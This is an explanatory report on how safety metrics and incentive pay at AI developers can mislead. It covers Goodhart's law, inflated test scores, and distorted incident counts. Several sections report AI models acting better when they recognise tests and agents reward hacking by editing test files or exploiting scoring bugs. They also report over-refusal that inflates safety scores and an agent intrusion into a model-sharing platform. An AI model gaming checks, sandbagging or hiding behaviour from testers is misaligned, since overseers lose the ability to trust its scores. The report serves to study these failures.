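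Their general formula also covers milder cases. In the example with *f* = (3, 4) and *g* = (5, 0), suppose the team would do some searching without a bonus, and each extra unit of hardening displaces *k* units of that searching. A unit of hardening is then worth 3 − 4*k* to the company, and the best rate is *b* = 0.6 − 0.8*k*. The rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2 if *k* is a half, and to zero if *k* is three quarters. Above that, the formula gives a negative rate, which would mean paying the team for worse scores. The team could then earn money by failing the test on purpose, so the company's best option is to pay no bonus.

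Paying for hardening would draw attention away from searching even if the score measured hardening perfectly. The two activities may also help each other, for example if hardening the chatbot teaches the team where to look for new attacks. In that case *k* is negative and the best rate is higher than 0.6.

The case for paying only a salary therefore depends heavily on what staff would do without a bonus. Team members who care about safety for its own sake will search for new attacks unprompted, and a bonus for the score could draw them away from that work. If they do not care, they would not do that work anyway, and the bonus at least gets them to harden the chatbot. Engineers who joined an AI developer because they worry about its technology are probably closer to the first case, but this is a guess about their motives and is not based on developers' records.

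The argument also assumes that the same people do both activities. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only for the first. The company could pay a hardening group by results and a search group a fixed salary. This would protect the searching, but the hardening group could still inflate its score.

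Some evidence from other industries fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which found that the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff instead of using independent agents was how hard it was to measure individual sales. They also contrast fast-food franchisees, who keep at least 90% of extra sales after royalties, with managers of company-owned restaurants, who typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. According to the theory, a franchisee will look after the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, whereas a manager with a strong sales bonus might neglect it.

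These patterns have other possible causes. Holmstrom and Milgrom use their theory to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, since it might encourage careless work. They concede that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make such a bonus useless anyway.

*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined more directly how companies choose measures, using data on bonus contracts for managers of car dealerships. It assessed the measures using two indicators of risk, two of distortion and one of how easily a manager could manipulate them. Companies appeared to choose the best available measure on these criteria for the main formula bonus, and its properties helped determine how much weight they gave it. They also seemed to use other measures to balance the incentives between tasks. This suggests that employers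 take distortion into account when designing bonuses, though it does not show how much work the managers neglected.

### The four variants of Goodhart's law

The multitask model applies when a person's pay depends on a measure. Goodhart's law is broader, since an indicator can also fail when a company merely uses it to choose between options. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that using a measure can destroy its relationship with the goal.

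**Regressional Goodhart** happens because an imperfect measure is partly noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose the company builds 20 versions of its chatbot, tests each on a fresh draw of 500 attacks and releases the one with the lowest attack success rate. If every version has a true rate of 6%, the chance that at least one scores 4% or lower is a little under half. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant is the easiest to deal with because statisticians know how to adjust for it, by expecting the winner's true quality to be closer to average than its score. The adjustment gives a more accurate estimate, but the company may still have released the wrong version. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

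**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among chatbots with attack success rates between 3% and 10%, a lower rate may be a good sign of safety. Near zero, the only way to lower the rate further may be to refuse more harmless requests.

The measuring instrument can also fail at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The team's judge model can fail in a similar way. If it wrongly marks two safe answers in every 500 as violations, the error hardly matters when the count is 30. When the count is three, most of the counted violations may be the judge's mistakes, and reducing the count to zero means training the chatbot to avoid harmless phrases that the judge wrongly flags.

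**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone intervenes on a measure that doesn't cause the goal. Suppose a developer notices that models with long safety reviews have had fewer incidents, because careful reviewers write more and catch more problems. If the developer then requires every review to run to 40 pages, reviewers will write more without being more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case in training language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a model that scores answers may learn to reward length. Selecting answers by those scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

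Such an intervention can fail even if the person making it understands the system perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine an engineer who uses a correct model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. If the engineer builds many in one place, the windmills slow the wind.

**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another person or system with aims of its own. In the imagined company, a member of the team might remove the hardest prompts from the pool. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form the cobra effect, after a perhaps legendary episode in colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a developer paid engineers for every weakness they fixed, an engineer might leave easy weaknesses in a new system to fix later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied models too weak to manipulate their own scores, but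 warned that later models might be able to.

Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves gaming, so a company that responds to every misleading score by looking for someone who gamed it will miss many of the causes. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together, so even when the company finds gaming, most of the error may have other causes.

### How much harm a misleading indicator can do

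The four variants describe how an indicator can fail but not how bad the result will be. Optimizing a flawed indicator harder may still advance the goal a little, achieve nothing, or make things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends largely on how often the indicator is wrong by a very large amount.

Some researchers model the indicator as the true goal plus an error, then ask whether score and goal still rise together among the options with the highest scores.

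If errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, very large ones almost never happen. An error more than five standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. Extreme values are much more common in distributions with heavy tails. Under a power law, for instance, doubling the size of an error might make it eight times rarer, however large it already is.

An extreme score comes from either a very good option or a very large error. When errors have heavier tails than the goal, error becomes the more likely explanation as scores get more extreme. Most faults in the imagined company's test might shift a score by a point or so. But if the judge model could not read some language, a chatbot that answered every forbidden request in that language might get a perfect score. A company that picked the highest-scoring of thousands of versions could easily end up with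 that chatbot.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further pressure on the indicator is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. If the errors (the differences between score and goal) are normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal weakens so slowly that the loss rarely matters. If the errors are exponentially distributed and the goal has an upper limit, the goal improves at first and then levels off. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's distribution, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

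How strictly a company can safely select on an indicator depends heavily on whether the indicator's errors are normal or heavy-tailed. Suppose the indicator has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal. By rough formulas, if the errors were normal, the company could select the top one in 50 billion options before the correlation faded. If they were heavy-tailed, selecting anything narrower than the top 14% could do harm, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

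Those results assume that the size of the error does not depend on the goal. In safety work it may well depend on it, because an unsafe model could have more ways to get a misleadingly high score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct one such case, in which the goal falls without limit as the score rises, even though the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines errors that are correlated with the goal. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, they find a benign outcome: the correlation between measure and goal weakens among top scorers, but the goal keeps rising with the score. If the goal's variance is four times the error's and the two are uncorrelated, options above a very high cut-off have a goal value of about 80% of the cut-off. This falls to 71% if goal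 and error have a correlation of 0.5, and rises to 100% if the correlation is −0.5.

They also give an example in which large errors tend to come with low values of the goal. In this case, the goal falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, and it falls faster when the errors have lighter tails. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the cut-off is 100, the goal drops from an average of 1 to about one ten-thousandth with a heavier tail, and to about one hundred-millionth with a lighter tail. Heavy tails are therefore a warning sign, but a developer also needs to know whether its worst models have the most inflated test scores.

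Developers seldom have that knowledge in advance. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand, so developers of general-purpose AI should limit how hard they optimise. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law the plausible default. This view goes further than the theorems, which show that the outcome depends on the errors but not which errors are typical. Majka and El-Mhamdi want researchers to find out how common heavy tails are in real applications.

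These results concern selection among options, so they apply to pay only by analogy. A higher bonus rate acts somewhat like stricter selection, because it gives staff more reason to look for whatever produces an extreme score. In the multitask model, the company can lose much of its surplus to that search (half in the worked example), but at the best bonus rate it never does worse than with no bonus. If the errors in a safety test have heavy tails, the same search could lead staff to the rare flaw that makes a dangerous model look perfect.

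## How safety test scores for AI models can be inflated

Producing a safety test score involves choosing the hazards and prompts, deciding how hard the testers will try, setting up the grading and picking a result to report. Researchers have found weaknesses at every step that would let staff inflate a score, but there is little public evidence that staff at AI developers have exploited them. The best-documented case of selective testing involves a ranking of chatbots' general quality rather than safety. There is also good evidence that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) themselves cheat on tests.

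### Choosing the hazards and prompts

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks with prompts fixed in advance. The creators of only 72 specified which risks they had left out. A model can score well on such tests and still fail in a way that nobody thought to test.

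The choice of benchmark can also decide which model looks safest. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and InjecAgent measures resistance to prompt injection. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether each one is unsafe. The R-Judge column below shows specificity, the share of harmless records the model judged harmless. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

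| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Each of these models ranked first among the 18 on one test, and Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on AgentHarm but last on specificity. A developer could truthfully publish whichever result looked best. Wang and colleagues don't consider the disagreement between tests a fault, because the tests measure different behaviours, but it means one test's score cannot be substituted for another's.

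Llama-3.1-8B's AgentHarm score may not reflect caution. The score improves whenever an agent fails to complete a harmful task, whether it refused or wasn't able to do it. The model is small, so limited ability could explain part of its lead.

The mix of prompts in a test also affects the score. Suppose 10% of attacks involving fraud and 1% of attacks involving explosives succeed against a chatbot. A test with equal numbers of each gives an attack success rate of 5.5%. If the team changes the mix to 10% fraud and 90% explosives, the rate falls to 1.9%, even though the chatbot is the same.

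Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate for each kind of request by how often people make such requests in real use. If one request in 20 involves fraud and one in 10,000 involves explosives, the chatbot would give forbidden help with fraud in about one in 200 of all requests, and with explosives in about one in a million. This makes it harder to hide a common problem behind a rare one. Severity also matters, since one answer about explosives could do more harm than many about fraud. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and the creators of just 14 gave a principled reason for their levels.

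### How hard the testers try

An attack success rate depends on the skill and persistence of the attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results launched in December 2026, includes a competition in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models. Of those attempts, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded, all made by just 1,179 of the participants (26%). Some of the others may not have tried for long. Even so, a company that recruited its testers from the unsuccessful 74% could report that thousands of people had attacked its model and failed.

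The measured success rate of attacks also depends on the number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 35% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 94% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards had a single-attempt rate of 17.8%, which would make success nearly certain within 200 independent attempts, but Anthropic measured 78.6%, evidently because repeated attacks kept failing in some of the test situations.

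A team could improve a model's safety score by allowing attackers fewer attempts, and readers cannot calculate the model's resistance to persistent attackers from a single-attempt score. Gray Swan states the number of attempts behind its scores, which varies from test to test. For chemical misuse, it reports the chance that one attempt will break a model's safeguards, but for prompt injection, it reports how often attackers succeed within 15 attempts. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the prompt injection success rates ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

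### Grading the answers

The imagined team's attack success rate fell from 6% to 4%, but changing the judge model could have caused the entire drop. If 30 of 500 attacks succeed and the new judge misses a third of them, the team records 20. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, includes evidence that judge models can favour their own answers. A developer that uses the same model as both chatbot and judge might therefore get more lenient marks.

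Testers also have to choose how to count unusable, or invalid, outputs. In the InjecAgent tests by Wang, Han and colleagues, the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%, depending on the model. At 38.7%, a test of 300 items yields 116 valid outputs and 184 invalid ones. Suppose attacks succeeded in 23 of the valid ones. The attack success rate is 20% if the testers discard the invalid outputs, 8% if they count them as safe and 69% if they count them as successful attacks.

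Someone also has to decide how harmful an answer must be to count as a violation. Suppose the judge rates the harm in each of 500 answers from 1 to 5, giving 20 answers a 4 or 5 and another 10 a 3. If the developer raises the cut-off for a violation from 3 to 4, the failure rate falls from 6% to 4%. Readers can't see this change from the percentage alone, and Yu and colleagues found that 79% of safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates.

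Each of these changes can have an honest reason. A new judge might make fewer mistakes, and a higher cut-off might exclude answers that nobody could misuse. The company can separate the effects of new grading from real changes in the chatbot by regrading last year's answers under the new rules. If last year's rate also falls from 6% to 4%, the chatbot has probably not become any safer.

### A chatbot that refuses everything

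An attack success rate does not measure over-refusal. Testers can detect it by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as how to kill a neighbour and how to kill a frozen computer program. The table compares three imagined chatbots on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests. Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmful requests that a chatbot resists and the share of harmless ones that it answers.

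| Chatbot | Attack success rate | Harmless requests refused | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 2% | 97% |
| B | 2% | 15% | 91.5% |
| C | 0% | 100% | 50% |

A bonus based only on attack success would favour chatbot C, which refuses everything. Balanced accuracy ranks A first, but it weights the two kinds of error equally. For requests about biological weapons, a developer might reasonably prefer B.

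Including harmless cases in a test does not help if the scoring formula gives no credit for handling them correctly. R-Judge contains 571 records, of which 52.7% are unsafe. Its headline score, *F*₁, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives it an F1 score of 0.690. Wang, Han and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The model best at recognising harmless records, o3-mini, scored only 0.702. If 80% of the records were unsafe, rather than 52.7%, the program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.889.

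Refusals can also improve a score for truthfulness. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in OpenAI's tests for false statements. The refusals kept the models from making errors but sharply limited their usefulness. A bonus for reducing false statements would have rewarded these refusals, although nothing suggests that Anthropic trained its models with such a bonus in mind.

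### Training on the test

Test contamination occurs when a model's training data include a test or close copies of it. This can happen by accident, since developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, where test questions often appear. It can also be deliberate. The imagined team could reword the 500 prompts in this year's test and train the chatbot to refuse the new versions. Searching the training data for exact matches to the test would not find them.

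Training on attacks is a standard way to make a chatbot more resistant and is not in itself cheating. A held-out test shows whether the chatbot has also become better at resisting other attacks. Suppose 4% of attacks from the team's pool succeed against the new chatbot, compared with 11% of 500 attacks the team has never seen. The seven-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is only about 1.7 points.

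The new attacks might be harder. The company could check this by running both sets on last year's chatbot, provided nobody had trained it on the pool. If 6% of the attacks from the pool and 7% of the new ones succeeded against the old chatbot, difficulty would account for only about one percentage point of the gap. Training on the pool would then probably explain most of the rest.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model recently scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cybersecurity skills, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have relied on knowledge of published vulnerabilities, though the rebuilt test may also have been harder. A high score on this test means that the model has a dangerous skill, so if that knowledge did raise the score, it made the model look more dangerous than it was, rather than safer.

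### Reporting the best of several runs

Even with a sound test, a developer can improve its published score by running the test several times and reporting the best result. Suppose a chatbot has a true failure rate of 5% and each run uses a fresh sample of 400 prompts. The standard error of one run is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent results should be about 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, which gives a failure rate of about 3.3%.

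If the developer pays a bonus for a rate of 4% or lower, as the imagined company does, extra runs also make the bonus much more likely:

| Independent runs | Expected lowest failure rate | Chance that the lowest is 4% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 21% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 38% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 70% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 91% |

Reporting the average of all ten runs would correct this, with a standard error of only about 0.3 points. Publishing a margin of error would not, because the usual formula is valid only if nobody selected the run. Rerunning the same 400 prompts produces less variation in scores to choose from, since the difficult prompts stay the same and only the randomness in the chatbot's answers changes the result.

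Selective reporting can happen without intent to deceive. An engineer who gets a surprisingly bad result may suspect a fault in the test, find one, fix it and rerun the test. If the engineer accepts good results without looking for faults, the published scores will be too favourable, even though every correction was justified.

Small differences in scores matter more when many models do well. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning they no longer clearly separated the best models. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers can't tell whether a one-point lead is more than luck.

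Outsiders usually cannot tell how many test runs a developer made. Developers have also become less transparent in general. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how researchers report AI evaluations, notes that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these comparisons and found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and ten that Google tested in the same period. It found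 none from academic laboratories.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much a company could gain by submitting several versions of a model to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and publishing only the best score. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but a company could have published the higher score. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

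These experiments are better evidence than the paper's simulations, which the paper describes inconsistently. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

Companies with many models in the Arena also receive more of its users' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. This is close to contamination, although the model need not have seen the actual test questions.

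Singh and colleagues documented the private testing but could not see the private scores, so they could not show that Meta or Google published its highest-scoring version. The Arena also permitted the practice. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models in the ranking. Cohere began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of its models to users less often than rival models. Their experiments nevertheless show that choosing which version to publish could change a model's rank.

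The Arena measures which answers people prefer, so this is not direct evidence about safety scores. But developers run many safety tests themselves and can repeat them without an outside organisation's permission.

### Safety scores that rise with general capability

Some safety scores improve simply because a model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how common this was among the models of the time. The title is their term for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety.

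They first gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They weighted the results so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. They then calculated the correlation between the capability score's ranking of the models and each safety benchmark's ranking. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings match, 0% means that they are unrelated and −100% means that one reverses the other.

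| Benchmark | A higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Less discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | More resistance to attack prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
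| WMDP biosecurity | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with capability than capability benchmarks typically did with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability.

If the imagined company paid its team for a high TruthfulQA score, the team might earn the bonus because colleagues had trained a larger model. Attack success rates carry less of this risk, because the more capable models tended to resist attacks slightly less well. A team paid for a low attack success rate could even lose its bonus because colleagues had made the model more capable.

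The formula used to calculate a safety score can tie it to capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 60% of the time when it claims to be 60% sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. In its simplest form, this is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that always states 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only because their accuracy does. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier scores and accuracy in language models, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration.

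Ren and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had reported results on one part of BBQ, a bias benchmark, as a measure of safety, which they called a mistake. BBQ's creators had included that part to check question answering, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability. The case shows that an inflated safety claim can be published, but not that anyone made the claim to earn a reward.

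More recent work found that these correlations depend heavily on the scoring formula and the choice of models. Wang, Han and colleagues compared R-Judge results with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 71% for balanced accuracy but only 16% for specificity. Another test measured whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and more capable models tended to do worse. The correlation was −44% across 21 models but −16% across 40.

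Correlations across small groups of models can be especially misleading. Wang, Han and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm scores and R-Judge specificity across seven models, with a correlation of −64%, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative. *Safetywashing* covers a larger sample of 26 models, but they are now several generations old, so its percentages may not hold for current models.

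### When a model recognises a test

A model can also get an inflated score because it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations it recognises as tests and 6% of all others. If it recognises 20% of the test scenarios, its measured rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5%. If the next version recognises 60%, the measured rate falls to 3%. Both versions would still misbehave in 6% of cases with users, and the score would have improved even though staff did nothing to raise it.

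OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates why safety test scores are hard to interpret. In its 2026 safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. But Astra's reasoning showed substantially more often than Sol's that it knew it was being tested.

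These findings do not establish that recognising a test caused the model to behave better. Testers would need to compare its behaviour in tests it recognised with its behaviour in similar tests it did not. This comparison could still miss cases of recognition, because testers detect it largely by reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and a model might recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

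A model's scores are distorted when it recognizes that it is being tested, and staff could exploit this. A team might notice that invented company names or unrealistic emails reveal its tests to the model, and leave them in because the scores are good. That would be gaming, although it would be very hard to distinguish from not having time to improve the tests.

### When AI agents cheat

AI agents now do much of the coding at leading developers, and staff can also use them to write tests or fix the weaknesses that tests reveal. An agent told to lower the attack success rate might alter the judge instead of improving the chatbot. The team could then receive its bonus without knowing the score was false.

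Agents have already cheated in similar ways. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR found that the models had not misunderstood the task, since they disavowed such strategies when asked about them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* connects the incident with flaws in how developers test agents.

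Gray Swan's tracker shows how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In a report quoted by TechRadar, Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate "very close to 0%", because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day.

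Cheating rates were much higher on CheatBench, a test from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Muse Spark 1.3 had the next lowest rate, at 39%, while Gemini and Grok models reached 75% and 78%. Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Grok on both tests, but its rate on CheatBench was almost three times its rate on Gray Swan's test, so developers can't use either figure to predict how often the model would cheat on their own work.

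Held-out tests may not be enough to catch cheating agents. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. A judge model was highly effective at identifying clear cases of cheating, and adding held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

Developers can also look for loopholes in a test before an agent finds them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks and built BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to search for ways to score well without doing the task. A developer could use a search like this to find and fix flaws in its safety tests, but a team whose bonus depends on the score could exploit the flaws instead.

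According to Gray Swan, AI agents can learn to cheat because developers often reward models during training for passing a check, and the models can learn to pass it without doing the task. The agent does not cheat for the team's bonus, and if the team knew nothing about the cheating, its inflated score would be a distortion rather than gaming by staff. Not knowing would be a weaker defence if the team had chosen an agent with a high published cheating rate and never checked its work.

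## How counts of incidents and completed safety work can be distorted

Incident counts are hard to check afterwards because the events can't be rerun, whereas an outside tester can often repeat a safety test. Counts of completed safety work are also hard to check, because the staff who do the work often record its completion themselves.

Most evidence on how people distort counts of incidents and completed safety work comes from factories and oil companies, not AI developers. Self-driving cars are the closest case, since they are AI systems.

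### Six ways to improve a count

Suppose the imagined company also pays its safety staff for keeping the number of serious incidents low. It defines a serious incident as a case where the released chatbot helped someone with a forbidden task. In one quarter, 40 such incidents occur.

Suppose a company's chatbot gives forbidden help 40 times. Engineers fix six of the problems on the spot without reporting them, which leaves 34. Staff rate another ten as minor because the user could have found the same information in a library, and the count falls to 24. Four cases came to light in the last week of March, but staff date them from April, when an investigator confirmed them, which leaves 20. Staff merge eight of these into one incident because they involved the same attack prompt, and the count falls to 13. They exclude three more because those happened in another company's app that runs the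 same model. The company records ten serious incidents.

Most of these decisions could be honest. Merging stops one fault from counting eight times, and a log that rates everything as serious doesn't help staff decide what to fix first. The bonus makes the decisions suspect because it gives staff a reason to look only for arguments that lower the count.

If the company rewards quick fixes, staff can also improve their results by closing items without resolving them. They can mark a weakness as a duplicate, as impossible to reproduce or as an acceptable risk, which shortens the list of open problems but leaves the weakness in place.

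The table gives hypothetical examples of the same six methods applied to red-team findings and to launch reviews, the safety checks a company completes before releasing a product.

| Method | Red-team findings | Launch reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting | A tester mentions a weakness in a chat but never files it | A small model update goes out without a review |
| Reclassifying severity | "High" becomes "medium" because the attack takes skill | An objection becomes a comment, which cannot block the launch |
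| Moving dates | The time allowed for a fix starts at confirmation, not discovery | Staff reset the deadline whenever the product plan changes |
| Merging events | Twelve successful attacks become one known weakness | One review covers five products |
| Narrowing what the count covers | Testers may attack the chatbot but not the tools it uses | The review covers the model but not its new memory feature |
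| Closing items unresolved | Staff block the exact prompt and close the finding | A reviewer approves the launch on condition that someone runs the missing test later |

If the company paid its red team for each finding, testers would instead have an incentive to inflate the count. They could split one weakness into twelve findings or file trivial ones.

### How an honest team can look worse

Suppose the team makes the chatbot safer, and the true number of incidents falls by 20%, from 100 in one year to 80 in the next. The team also improves its monitoring, so it detects 80% of incidents instead of 50%. Recorded incidents then rise by 28%, from 50 to 64.

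Suppose a chatbot has 100 incidents a year and its team detects 50% of them, so the team records 50. If the team reduces the true number to 80 but detects more than 62.5% of them, its count goes up. A less careful team with the same starting figures could leave its chatbot as it was and let detection slip to 40%, and its count would fall to 40. A bonus for fewer recorded incidents would go to the less careful team, even though its chatbot is no safer than before.

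Changes in use can also make incident counts misleading. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that a system with more users has more opportunities to fail, so a count of failures means little without a measure of exposure. If conversations with the safer chatbot doubled during the year, its recorded incidents per conversation fell by 36%, even though the count rose by 28%.

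When incidents are divided by use, a company can also lower the rate without changing how its chatbot handles dangerous requests. For example, it could offer the chatbot free to a translation service and gain millions of conversations in which almost nobody asks for anything forbidden.

### Rewards and injury reports

Employers have long rewarded workers for low injury rates, and critics have long suspected that this discourages workers from reporting injuries. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined this in *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012). GAO distinguished rate-based schemes, such as a $100 bonus for a year with no reported injuries, from behaviour-based schemes, such as a gift card for pointing out a hazard.

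GAO surveyed a representative sample of American manufacturing sites and estimated that 22% had rate-based schemes in 2010 and 14% had behaviour-based ones. Other policies that might discourage reporting were more common. Almost 70% of sites had systems for disciplining workers over unsafe behaviour, and 56% tested workers for drugs and alcohol after an incident.

GAO also searched ten years of research and found six studies of safety incentive schemes. Only two looked at the effect on reporting, and both concluded there was none. The experts and industry officials GAO interviewed nevertheless thought that rate-based schemes might discourage workers from reporting injuries. Two studies are not enough to prove them wrong, especially as the effect is hard to measure, because recorded injuries fall both when fewer workers are hurt and when fewer report their injuries.

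The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, sided with the experts. It already barred employers with rate-based schemes from one of its programmes that excuse exemplary sites from routine inspections. In a March 2012 memo, it warned that linking supervisors' bonuses to lower reported injury rates could lead to unlawful discrimination against workers who report injuries. In 2016 OSHA adopted a rule against punishing workers for reporting injuries and warned that some rate-based rewards could break it. It softened this position in a 2018 memo, which accepted such rewards as long as employers did not use them in a way that discouraged reporting, and suggested precautions such as also rewarding workers who identify hazards.

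Workers fail to report many injuries even without a bonus at stake. Kyung, Lee and colleagues reviewed 20 American studies, nearly all one-off surveys, in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (2023). Depending on the study, between 20% and 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness to management or had not claimed compensation for it. The range is wide partly because the studies asked different questions. The 20% figure comes from carpentry apprentices asked about any injury in their working lives, while the 91% is the share of nursing home staff with low back pain who had not filed a compensation claim.

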